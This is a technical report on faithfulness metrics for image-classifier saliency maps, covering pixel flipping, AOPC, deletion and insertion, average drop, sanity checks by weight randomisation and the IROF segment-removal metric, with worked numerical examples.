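# Evaluation metrics for saliency maps: IROF, the Gomez et al. metrics and the trustworthiness of faithfulness scores

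## What a saliency map claims and how its quality can be judged

A saliency map is an array of numbers that rate how important each pixel or region of an image is to the output of an image classifier. The classifier is usually a neural network, and its output for a given class, called the class score, is usually a probability. Engineers lay the map over the image as a heatmap to check whether the network relies on sensible evidence. Researchers have proposed dozens of saliency methods, which produce these maps, and two methods often give different maps for the same image and network. Evaluation metrics are meant to show which map to trust. Many of them remove the pixels that the map marks as important and measure how far the class score falls.

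A network might give a photograph of a junco, a small North American songbird, a score of 0.95 for the class "junco". If the saliency map is bright over the bird's head and dark over the branch it sits on, anyone who reads it as an explanation will conclude that the head drove the score and the branch hardly mattered. This conclusion is only about how this network scored this photograph. It doesn't describe how ornithologists recognise juncos, it may not hold for the network's next picture, and it can be false even if it looks sensible.

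### Saliency methods in brief

Several common methods start from the gradient. Plain gradient saliency is the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, so a pixel gets a high value if a tiny change in it would move the score a lot. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps, which makes the result less grainy. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero each time the gradient passes backwards through a ReLU, a unit used in most image networks that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Its maps look crisp, and people tend to like them.

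Integrated Gradients compares the image $x$ with a baseline image $b$, often all black, that stands for the absence of any content. For each pixel $i$ it adds up the gradient of the class score $S$ along the straight line from $b$ to $x$, then multiplies the total by the difference between the pixel's two values:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{(1-t)\,b \,+\, t\,x}\,dt$$

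The values sum to the difference between the score of the image and the score of the baseline.

Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer of the network, whose channels respond to larger patterns such as a beak or a wheel. It weights each channel by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel, adds the channels up and keeps the positive part. The resulting map is coarse. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, it is a grid of 7 by 7 cells, which software stretches to the size of the image. Grad-CAM++ computes the weights from the gradients differently, while Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM compute them without gradients. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

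Other methods need only the network's inputs and outputs. RISE covers the image with many random masks and averages the masks, weighting each by the class score the network gives the masked image. LIME hides random sets of image regions and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. The model's coefficients form the map. SHAP approximates Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a payoff among players. A region's Shapley value is the change in the score when that region is added to the ones before it, averaged over every possible order of adding the regions.

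These methods do not all estimate the same quantity. For example, suppose a model's output is $3x_1 + x_2$ and its input is $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 2$. The gradient is (3, 1), so the first input is more important. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives (0, 2), which credits the second input with the entire output. Both answers are correct, because the gradient describes how the output would change if the inputs changed, while Integrated Gradients describes where the current output came from. Sarpong and Commey (2026) make the general point in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every such method divides the credit for one prediction among the features relative to chosen assumptions, for instance about what an absent feature looks like. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations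 of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Why there is no true map

For most machine learning tasks, a dataset holds the right answers. Saliency maps have no such answers to be compared with, because people can label where the bird is in a photograph but not which pixels the network used. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) call this the Challenge of Unverifiability in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*. It also prevents anyone from directly checking a score computed from the explanation.

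Every weight in a network is open to inspection, but even a full record of the computation does not determine each pixel's share in it. Suppose a network gives "junco" a score of 1 when both the beak and the eye are visible and 0 otherwise. Each part seems to deserve full credit because hiding it reduces the score to 0, but also no credit because showing it alone leaves the score at 0. Shapley values give each part half the credit. Real networks combine thousands of pixels in this way.

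Researchers can build artificial tasks in which only one part of the image determines the correct answer. This helps, but Hedström and colleagues warn that that part may not match what the network learned to rely on. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tried early on to generate images by rule so that they would know the true maps. This required very simple models, and the results did not resemble those from more complex models and datasets.

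### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately a map reflects what the model's output depended on; some papers call it fidelity. Plausibility is how convincing the map looks to a person. A map can easily have one without the other. For example, a network for detecting skin cancer might learn to look for the ruler that doctors often lay beside a suspicious lesion. A heatmap centred on the lesion would convince a dermatologist but be wrong, because the network did not use the lesion. A faithful heatmap would mark the ruler, and it would look like a malfunction.

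The dermatologist cannot tell these cases apart by looking. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri et al., 2025), a review of evaluation metrics, points out that an odd heatmap may be the fault of the model or of the explanation, and that a person who guesses wrongly either loses trust in a good model or gains trust in a bad one. The second error seems more dangerous here, since the convincing map would help the ruler-reading network get into a clinic. Studies with human viewers are a poor way to find out whether explanations are true, though they remain the right way to find out whether explanations help people.

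### Families of metrics

Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that propose a metric for explanations or a variant of one, and merged these into 41 groups. The table uses a coarser division, which Hedström and colleagues take from the software toolkit Quantus, and gives five of its six families. The examples come from the experiments in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin et al., 2023), except for localisation, where they come from *LaFAM* (Karjauv and Albayrak, 2024).

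| Family | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Does the map match what the class score depended on? | Correlation between a feature's saliency and the fall in class score when that feature is perturbed |
| Localisation | Do the high values fall on the labelled object? | Pointing Game: whether the most salient point lies on the object |
| Robustness | Does the map stay nearly the same when the image changes slightly? | Max-Sensitivity: how far the map moves under tiny changes to the image |
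| Complexity | Is the map concise? | Entropy of the pixels' shares in the total saliency |
| Randomisation | Does the map change when random numbers replace the model's learned weights? | Similarity of the maps before and after the replacement |

The sixth family checks axioms, mathematical properties that a good method ought to have. Tomsett and colleagues note that satisfying axioms can guarantee little, because a useless map that gives every pixel the same value satisfies several of the proposed ones. That map would also be perfectly robust, since it never changes.

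Localisation metrics compare the map with an outline of the object drawn by people. The outline shows where the object is, but the network may have relied on other parts of the image. Karjauv and Albayrak show photographs that a network misclassified, in which Grad-CAM highlighted a different object from the labelled one. A localisation metric counts that as an error, even though the map may well show correctly why the network gave the wrong answer.

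That leaves faithfulness as the property that matters most to anyone who wants to know what a model did, and the rest of this report is mainly about it. Much of the research is too. In the review by Dembinsky and colleagues, 18 of the 41 groups of metrics address faithfulness directly. One of these groups covers metrics that perturb features in the order given by the map, and it has 75 references, the second most of any group.

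### Two controls: random ordering and edge detection

Without a true map to compare against, it helps to have worthless maps as a baseline. Tomsett and colleagues used two kinds, both of which recur in later work. One ranks the pixels at random. If a method's maps score no better than this, either they carry no information about the model or the metric fails to detect it, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

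The other control is Sobel edge detection, which marks places where brightness changes sharply by comparing each pixel's neighbours on opposite sides. It uses no network or training data. Yet edges often belong to the object, so a Sobel map can look like a good explanation and could beat a random ordering for reasons unrelated to the model, which makes it the harder control to pass. The online catalogue of metrics from DFKI, the German research centre behind *Unifying VXAI*, lists random selections and edge detectors among the baselines for perturbation metrics.

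### The randomisation test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) largely brought edge detectors into this debate with *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, where they noted that the output of some saliency methods closely resembles that of an edge detector. They reasoned that a map which explains a trained network should change when the network loses what it has learned. To test this, they took Inception v3, a network trained on the large photo collection ImageNet, and replaced its weights with random numbers block by block, from the output layer to the input. After each of 17 steps, they recomputed the maps and measured how similar they were to the originals. They ran the same test on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

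The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the network's layers were randomised, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM gave almost the same maps throughout, even when every layer was random. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of the junco remained visible after several blocks of randomisation, but the pattern of positive and negative values lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were random, a change that a person looking at the heatmap would have missed.

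In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to memorise shuffled training labels. The networks exceeded 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still assigned positive importance to most of a handwritten zero. The paper's analysis of a network with a single convolutional layer suggests why some maps behave this way. The gradient at a pixel depends on which ReLU units around it are active. That pattern is constant across a uniform patch of the image and changes at an edge, so edges show up in the map whatever the weights are.

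The test soon became a common reason for rejecting methods, though its design does not justify that use. Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, observe that the test has no set threshold for how different two maps must be for a method to pass. The missing threshold matters because on SSIM, a similarity measure that compares the local structure of two images, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

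Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, also argue that because a single centred object fills most of the picture in ImageNet and in the digit data, a trained and an untrained network may both respond to it, and a perfectly good method would then give similar maps for both. They built tasks without this feature, including one where each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of the two determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now passed the test, marking only the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the random one. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map must depend on the model, but they object that a careful version of the test passes both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation, and so gives no reason to prefer either.

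Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, go further, and their objection is the more damaging one for anybody who wants to rank methods by this test. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the maps are pure noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity. A method that outputs random numbers therefore gets an excellent result, and noisy methods such as the plain gradient gain an advantage they have not earned. Moreover, randomising the top of a network leaves the lower layers intact. Whatever those layers ignore stays irrelevant to the output, so a faithful map ought to keep some of its shape.

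Binder and colleagues then scored the same methods by blurring image regions in the order given by each map and measuring how the class score changed. Guided Backpropagation, which does badly on tests that randomize the model's weights, clearly outperformed the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients.

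## Scores from removing or restoring pixels

Many faithfulness metrics use the same procedure as Binder and colleagues, who blurred image regions in the order each map ranked them. It assumes that destroying a region should lower the class score if the score depended on that region. The procedure needs only the network, the image and the map, and it has four steps.

1. Divide the image into regions, which may be single pixels, and rank them by saliency.
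2. Replace the top-ranked region with something uninformative, such as black.
3. Run the network on the altered image and record the class score. Then remove the next region as well, and so on down the ranking.
4. Plot the scores against the share of the image removed, and reduce this removal curve to a single number, usually an area.

If the map ranks the regions correctly, the curve should fall steeply at the start.

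Each step leaves choices to the evaluator. The regions can be single pixels, squares or irregular segments. The replacement can be black, grey, random colours or a blurred copy of the original. The network may behave erratically on any of these unnatural images. Some evaluators remove the whole image and others stop after a few per cent. They can also start with the least important region, but this is ambiguous for maps with negative values, because "least important" could mean the most negative value or the one nearest zero. Evaluators also choose whether to divide the curve by its starting height.

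The recorded score can be a probability or a logit, which is the network's raw output for a class before the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. With two classes, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the class's logit minus the other class's logit. Suppose that removing one patch lowers $d$ from 6 to 4, and removing a second patch lowers it from 4 to 0. The second patch is twice as important as the first when measured by the change in $d$. But the probability falls from 0.998 to 0.982 and then to 0.5, which makes the second patch about 30 times as important. A class's probability can also fall just because another class's logit has risen.

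### Pixel flipping and AOPC

The procedure goes back to *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015). Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) is a saliency method that passes the class score backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer among the units that contributed to it. To test LRP's maps, Bach and colleagues took handwritten digits with pixel values from −1 (white) to 1 (black) and multiplied the pixels by −1, starting with the most relevant. This pixel flipping turns black into white and white into black.

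Averaged over about a thousand threes and a thousand fours, the network's output for the correct digit fell sharply. It fell only slowly when Bach and colleagues began with pixels whose relevance was close to zero. Some of the most relevant pixels lay on the blank background, where a localisation metric would have counted them as mistakes, but flipping the highest-ranked of these turned a three into an eight. Bach and colleagues presented their results as curves and did not reduce them to one number.

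Pixels in a photograph have no obvious opposite. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, therefore replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours. They summarised the curve by the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big) \right\rangle$$

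Here $f$ is the class score, $x^{(0)}$ is the original image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals, $L$ is the number of removals, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. A higher AOPC is better. Tomsett and colleagues start the sum at 1 and keep the factor $1/(L+1)$, which gives the same value because the term for $k=0$ is always zero.

Samek and colleagues removed only the first 100 squares, or 15.7% of each image, because they cared only about the order of the relevant regions. They used 5,040 images from each of three datasets and repeated the process ten times to even out the effect of the random colours. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets. Maps based on the size of the gradient did worse than a random order on SUN397, a collection of scenes, but did better than random, at least initially, on the dataset that the same network was trained on. The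 paper's explanation is that the network's gradients are unreliable on images unlike its training data. If so, a poor AOPC can result from the pairing of network and dataset as well as from the saliency method.

This order of removal is most relevant first, or MoRF. In an appendix, Samek and colleagues also remove the least relevant regions first (LeRF), in which case the score should stay high until near the end. They measure the gap between the two curves as the area between perturbation curves:

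$$\mathrm{ABPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(k)}_{\mathrm{LeRF}}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}_{\mathrm{MoRF}}\big) \right\rangle$$

According to the DFKI catalogue, MoRF tests whether the regions that the map ranks highest are necessary for the network's prediction, and LeRF tests whether they are sufficient. The two tests can rank methods differently. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) scores MoRF by the area over the curve and LeRF by the area under the curve, so higher is better for both.

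### Deletion and insertion

The best-known versions come from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), which also introduced the saliency method of that name. Its deletion metric sets pixels to zero, most important first, until none are left, and takes the area under the curve. Later papers call this area DAUC, and lower is better. Its insertion metric starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, most important first. The area under this curve is the IAUC, and higher is better.

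Petsiuk and colleagues restore pixels onto a blurred image because a plain background can create false evidence. An oval patch, for example, might look like a balloon to the network. Blurring reduces this problem. For deletion they replace pixels with black, since a good classifier can fill in the missing detail of a small blurred region from its surroundings. If both metrics used the same replacement, insertion would pass through exactly the same images as LeRF deletion, in reverse, and DFKI treats the two as equivalent. They are different tests when deletion uses black and insertion uses blur.

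On ImageNet photographs and the network ResNet-50, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.727, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. RISE may have had an advantage because its random masking is close to what the deletion metric does. LRP also came first in a paper that shared several authors with the one that proposed it. Both results may be correct, but comparisons by people who did not develop any of the methods being tested deserve more weight.

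The areas also depend on how confident the network is. All four methods that Petsiuk and colleagues compared had lower deletion and insertion scores on VGG16 than on ResNet-50. A lower score is better for deletion but worse for insertion. Both scores would be lower if VGG16 gave lower probabilities throughout.

In *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) remove much of this dependence by dividing every score by the highest one on the curve before computing the area, which Petsiuk and colleagues do not do. Gomez and colleagues also black out the image area under one saliency map cell at a time. For a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM map and an image 224 pixels wide, this takes 49 steps of 32 by 32 pixels each.

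*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), which proposes its own saliency method, reports that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion. Insertion starts from an almost empty image, so restoring secondary evidence early helps. The paper prefers deletion because its first steps, where a good map has most of its effect, stay close to the image being explained. That seems right for a question about one particular image, though the later steps of a full deletion are as far from that image as the first steps of insertion.

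### A worked example with four patches

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a junco a score of 0.9, and a saliency map ranks four equal patches in the order head, wing, branch, sky. As the evaluator blacks them out in that order, the score falls to 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The trapezoid rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines, so the first and last scores count half:

$$\mathrm{DAUC} = 0.25\left(\tfrac{0.9}{2} + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + \tfrac{0.1}{2}\right) = 0.375$$

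Dividing by the highest score, 0.9, gives 0.417. For AOPC, the drops from the original score are 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. They sum to 2.5, and dividing by $L+1=5$ gives 0.5.

Suppose a second map ranks the wing above the head, and removing the wing alone lowers the score only to 0.8. Once both patches are gone, the image is the same as with the first map, so the remaining scores do not change. The table also includes the first map's LeRF order, assuming the score falls to 0.88, 0.82, 0.6 and 0.1.

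| Order of removal | Scores | Area under curve | Area divided by 0.9 | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, wing, branch, sky | 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.375 | 0.417 | 0.50 |
| Wing, head, branch, sky | 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.450 | 0.500 | 0.44 |
| Sky, branch, wing, head | 0.9, 0.88, 0.82, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.700 | 0.778 | 0.24 |

Both MoRF metrics prefer the first map, as they should. The ABPC of the first map is 0.50 − 0.24 = 0.26.

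AOPC is the original score minus the plain average of all the scores on the curve, here 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. With complete removal, every removal order starts at 0.9 and ends at 0.1, so AOPC and the unnormalised area both depend only on the sum of the three scores in between and must rank any two maps of this image the same way. The rankings can differ if the evaluator stops early, because the last score then varies, and it counts fully in AOPC but only half in the area. They can also differ when an evaluator averages normalised areas over many images, because normalising gives more weight to images with low starting scores.

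The scores depend on conventions for averaging and for how many patches to remove. Dividing by $L$ instead of $L+1$ would raise the first map's AOPC from 0.5 to 0.625, and stopping after two patches would lower it to 0.333. The saliency values affect the score only by setting the order of the patches, so Gomez and colleagues designed new metrics to take the values into account.

### Masking the image once

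A cheaper test alters the image only once. Chattopadhay and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, multiply the image by its saliency map, so that a pixel with saliency 1 keeps its brightness and a pixel with saliency 0 turns black. If $Y_i$ is the class score for image $i$ and $O_i$ is the score for the masked version, the two main metrics over $N$ images are

$$\text{Average drop} = \frac{100\%}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\,Y_i-O_i)}{Y_i}$$

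$$\text{Increase in confidence} = \frac{100\%}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[Y_i<O_i]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose masking lowers the score of one image from 0.9 to 0.72 and raises that of another from 0.5 to 0.6. The first has a drop of 20% and the second counts as zero, so the average drop is 10% and the increase in confidence is 50%. A low average drop is good, and so is a high increase in confidence, which would suggest that the map hid distracting background.

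On ImageNet, Grad-CAM++ had an average drop of 36.8% against 46.6% for Grad-CAM, and an increase in confidence of 17.1% against 13.4%. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) later examined the source of this advantage using a variant of these metrics, which takes the geometric mean of the proportions to express one method's performance as a multiple of another's. Grad-CAM++ beat Grad-CAM by factors of 1.24 and 1.27, but it beat a version of Grad-CAM that keeps only the positive gradients by factors of just 1.06 and 1.01. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from dropping the negative gradients.

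Average drop in deletion, which Gomez and colleagues attribute to Jung and colleagues, masks the salient areas instead of the others, so a larger drop is better. Poppi and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, argue that a map should ideally contain the minimum set of pixels needed to explain the output, but neither this metric nor average drop penalises a map for marking too much. A map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the image intact under average drop and gets a perfect score of zero. Under average drop in deletion, the same map blacks out the whole image, which usually produces a very large drop. Increase in confidence does slightly better, because this map never raises a score and so gets 0%.

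### Correlating saliency with single removals

Removal curves become harder to interpret with each step, since every score reflects all the earlier removals. The alternative is to remove one feature, record the change, put the feature back and move on to the next. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, correlate these changes with the relevance that the explanation gives each feature. Tomsett and colleagues write the metric for images as

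$$F = \big\langle \rho(R, \Delta) \big\rangle, \qquad \Delta_i = f(x) - f(x_i)$$

where $R_i$ is the saliency of pixel $i$, $x_i$ is the image with only that pixel altered, and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of numbers lie on a rising straight line. The average is over images.

In the junco example, suppose that removing the head, wing, branch and sky separately lowers the score by 0.4, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02, and that the map gives them saliencies of 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The correlation is 0.93. It is below 1 because the map gives the wing more than half the saliency of the head, although removing the wing lowers the score only a quarter as much. This mismatch would not affect a removal curve, since the map ranks the regions in the correct order.

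Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first used the metric in an easier setting than image classification, on tables of data and on concepts that a network had learned from handwritten digits. Their networks compute a weighted sum of features, so setting a weight to zero removes the feature cleanly. They warn that removal is less meaningful in an ordinary image network, where the evaluator has to paint pixels black or an average colour. Testing every pixel of a 224 by 224 photograph also takes over 50,000 runs of the network. Tomsett and colleagues used images of only 32 by 32 pixels and still tested just 100 of the 1,024 positions, chosen at random.

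### Interacting and redundant pixels

Both ways of removing pixels can give misleading results if the effect of one region depends on another. For example, a network might recognise a car as long as it can detect at least one wheel. A photograph has four equal patches: left wheel, right wheel, tree and road. The score is 0.9 with everything visible and 0.1 without wheels. Removing the tree lowers the score by 0.02 if a wheel is visible, and removing the road has no effect.

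A sensible map gives both wheels the value 1 and the other patches 0. Removing either wheel alone changes nothing, because the other one remains. The changes from single removals are 0, 0, 0.02 and 0, and their correlation with the map is −0.58. The metric of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola would therefore score this map below an uninformative one and, for the same reason, give a high score to a map that marked only the tree.

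Cumulative deletion handles this case better. When a map ranks both wheels first, the scores are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the area is 0.40. A map that ranks the right wheel last, behind the tree and the road, gets a much worse area of 0.79. Insertion on a black background does not penalize that mistake. Restoring the left wheel first brings the score to 0.88. Restoring the right wheel then adds nothing, while the tree adds 0.02. The map that ranks the right wheel last therefore gets an area of 0.795, slightly better than the 0.79 for the map that ranks both wheels first.

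The opposite happens if two regions work only in combination, like the beak and the eye in the earlier junco example. Removing either one alone lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the two drops add up to 2, although the full score is only 1. In cumulative deletion, if the beak is removed first, the score drops to 0 immediately and the eye's rank no longer matters. With two irrelevant patches in the image, a map that ranks the eye last gets the same area, 0.125, as one that ranks it second. Insertion gives these maps different areas, 0.125 and 0.625 respectively.

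Deletion can therefore miss an error when regions are needed together, and insertion can miss one when either region is enough on its own. This is a good reason to report both scores, but it does not solve the problem, because a real network combines regions in both ways at once and the evaluator does not know which case applies.

If a classifier can fill in a small gap from its surroundings, as Petsiuk and colleagues observe, then altering one pixel of a large photograph will barely change the score, even in the middle of the object. The correlation is then computed from very small differences, some of which probably have little to do with what the network relied on. Removing larger regions reduces this problem but treats every pixel in a region the same.

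### Settings from paper to paper

Researchers still use these metrics regularly. DFKI's list of papers that perturb features in the order given by an explanation starts with Bach and colleagues in 2015 and ends in 2024, with 18 entries from 2022 or later. Sarpong and Commey used "insertion-deletion" as a search term for their 2026 survey, along with terms such as "faithfulness" and "sanity check". But readers can tell little from a metric's name about how a paper computed it. Tomsett and colleagues found little consistency in the literature, and the main papers discussed above differ at almost every step.

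| Source | Removed at each step | Replacement | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bach and colleagues | Single pixels, in order | Pixel value times −1 | Curves only |
| Samek and colleagues | Squares of 9 by 9 pixels, up to 15.7% of the image | Random colours | AOPC |
| Petsiuk and colleagues | A fixed number of pixels, up to the whole image | Black for deletion, blurred start for insertion | Area under the curve |
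| Tomsett and colleagues | Single pixels in images of 32 by 32 | Dataset mean or random colours | AOPC for MoRF and LeRF |
| Gomez and colleagues | One cell of the saliency map, up to the whole image | Black for deletion, blurred start for insertion | Area after division by the highest score |

Later papers vary these tests further. *Supplementary Materials for Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* uses steps of 10% of the pixels for deletion and insertion, compared with 1% in the example digits of Bach and colleagues. It scores every map twice, once for the class the network predicted and once for the correct class. It also includes MoRF and LeRF tests from 10% to 90%, and states that a lower area is better for both. For LeRF this must be a slip, since the same passage explains that a good map should keep the network accurate for as long as possible, which raises the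 area.

The settings can even differ between methods within one study. *Explainable artificial intelligence in deep learning–based detection of aortic elongation* applied pixel flipping to 70 chest X-rays that showed a lengthened aorta. It set single pixels to zero for Grad-CAM but whole segments for LIME. If LIME's curve falls faster per step, that may only be because each step removes more of the image.

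Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare. On ImageNet, RISE has an insertion score of 0.727 in the paper that introduced it and 0.50 in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021). LIME scores 0.694 and 0.34, so RISE's lead is 0.03 in the first paper and 0.16 in the second. RISE's deletion score also differs, but it is better in the second paper, at 0.044 compared with 0.108 (lower is better). Differences between the networks may account for part of this, and the published scores are not enough to tell how much comes from the settings.

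## IROF: removing image segments instead of pixels

Papers differ in the size of the region they remove. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so removing one barely changes the class score. Rieger and Hansen (2020) therefore conclude in *IROF* that the saliency of a single pixel is a poor indicator of the importance of the feature it belongs to. Their metric, Iterative Removal of Features (IROF), removes whole segments, which are groups of adjacent, similar pixels.

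This makes the most difference for grainy maps. A smooth map such as Grad-CAM's gives neighbouring pixels similar ranks, so pixel deletion soon removes the whole beak anyway. The top pixels of a plain gradient map are scattered over the bird, and deleting them leaves many small holes in the image. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that the two tests can disagree for this reason. A method that finds the few pixels whose removal most affects the network could do well on pixel deletion and badly on IROF, while a method that finds the right regions could do the opposite.

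### The algorithm

IROF needs an image, its saliency map, the network and a segmentation algorithm. Rieger and Hansen use SLIC, which groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour.

1. Divide the image into 300 segments with SLIC.
2. Average the saliency values within each segment.
3. Rank the segments from the highest average to the lowest.
4. Fill the top segment with the mean colour of the whole dataset and record the class score. Then fill the next segment as well, and so on until no segment is left.
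5. Divide every score by the score of the original image, and plot the results against the number of segments removed.
6. Take the area over this curve (AOC), and average it over many images.

In symbols, the score of a saliency method $e$ on $N$ images is

$$r_n(l) = \frac{S\big(x_n^{(l)}\big)}{S\big(x_n^{(0)}\big)}, \quad l = 0, 1, \dots, L, \qquad \mathrm{IROF}(e) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathrm{AOC}(r_n)$$

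where $S$ is the class score, $x_n^{(l)}$ is image $n$ after the removal of its $l$ top-ranked segments, $L$ is the number of segments, and $r_n$ is the normalised curve for image $n$. A higher score is better. The formula leaves open how to compute the area. Wood, Karakuş and Eyüpoğlu (2026), in *Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis*, use the trapezoid rule and write it out:

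$$\mathrm{AOC} = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K}(f_k - f_{k-1})\,\frac{p_k + p_{k-1}}{2p_0}$$

Here $f_k$ is the share of segments removed after step $k$, $p_k$ is the class score at that point and $K$ is the number of steps. In the earlier four-patch junco example, the area under the normalised curve was 0.417 for the first map. If the patches were segments, that image would have an AOC of $1 - 0.417 = 0.583$.

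Rieger and Hansen state that dividing by the original score keeps the curve between 0 and 1. This is usually true, but the curve can rise above 1 if the network becomes more confident when a distracting segment is removed. This made 39 of Wood and colleagues' 360 AOC values negative. Gomez and colleagues avoid the problem in their version of deletion by dividing by the highest score on the curve.

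### Mean importance and total importance

Ranking segments by their average saliency could place a small segment ahead of a larger one that affects the class score more. Suppose an image has a head segment of 100 pixels and a body segment of 400 pixels, and the original class score is 1. Removing the head lowers the score by 0.3, removing the body lowers it by 0.7, and the two effects add up. A perfectly accurate map could divide each drop equally among the pixels responsible, giving each head pixel 0.003 and each body pixel 0.00175.

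The body has more than twice the total saliency of the head, but the head has the higher average, so IROF removes the head first. The scores are then 1, 0.7 and 0. If a less accurate map gave the body the higher average, the scores would be 1, 0.3 and 0.

| Removed first | AOC if the axis counts segments, as in IROF | AOC if the axis counts pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Head (higher average) | 0.40 | 0.55 |
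| Body (higher total) | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The accurate map gets the worse IROF score because step 3 ranks segments by saliency per pixel, while step 5 counts each segment as one step regardless of its size. Plotting the scores against the share of pixels removed would correct this, and so would ranking segments by total saliency. SLIC tends to produce segments of similar size, so the effect is probably small in most photographs. Wood and colleagues list the unequal segment areas among the limitations of their study.

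### What "low resource" means

Rieger and Hansen call IROF a low-resource metric. With 300 segments, scoring one map takes 301 runs of the network, including one on the original image. Scoring eight methods on 100 images takes about 241,000 runs, less than a fifth of one pass through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images.

Rieger and Hansen contrast IROF with ROAR (Remove and Retrain), which trains new networks on masked images, but they left ROAR out of their experiments because of the computing time it needs. ROAR requires 25 retrainings per saliency method, and training ResNet-50 on eight GPUs took 29 hours in the work they cite. For eight methods, this comes to 5,800 hours, or the 241 days they estimate. The count of eight seems to include their two uninformative baselines.

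IROF does not save computation compared with the older removal curves, which also need no retraining. Samek and colleagues removed 100 squares per image, which takes about a third as many runs as IROF (though they repeated the process to average out their random colours). IROF's running time grows in proportion to the number of segments, so an evaluator can save time by using fewer. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* uses about 100.

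### Validation against random removal

To show that IROF improves on earlier metrics, Rieger and Hansen tested how well each metric distinguished a saliency method from random choice. For every image, they removed the 10% of segments that the map ranked highest and, separately, a random 10%, and compared the falls in class score. They did the same with an equal number of single pixels and with the squares of Samek and colleagues. They then computed a paired t-statistic, which is the average difference between the two falls divided by its standard error. A larger t means the metric separated the map from random removal more clearly.

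| What the evaluator removed | Gradient saliency, 40 images: t (p-value) | Grad-CAM, 50 images: t (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| Segments, mean colour | 5.44 (<0.001) | 7.81 (<0.001) |
| Segments, black | 1.58 (0.122) | 4.73 (<0.001) |
| Squares | 2.77 (0.009) | 3.32 (0.002) |
| Pixels, mean colour | 2.10 (0.043) | 3.26 (0.002) |
| Pixels, black | 1.92 (0.062) | −1.75 (0.089) |

Segments filled with the mean colour have the highest t in both columns. With black, segments lose their advantage for gradient saliency, where IROF comes last. The choice of colour matters at least as much here as the choice between segments and pixels. The negative value for Grad-CAM means that random black pixels lowered the class score more than the pixels Grad-CAM ranked highest, probably because dots scattered over the whole picture do more damage than one compact dark patch.

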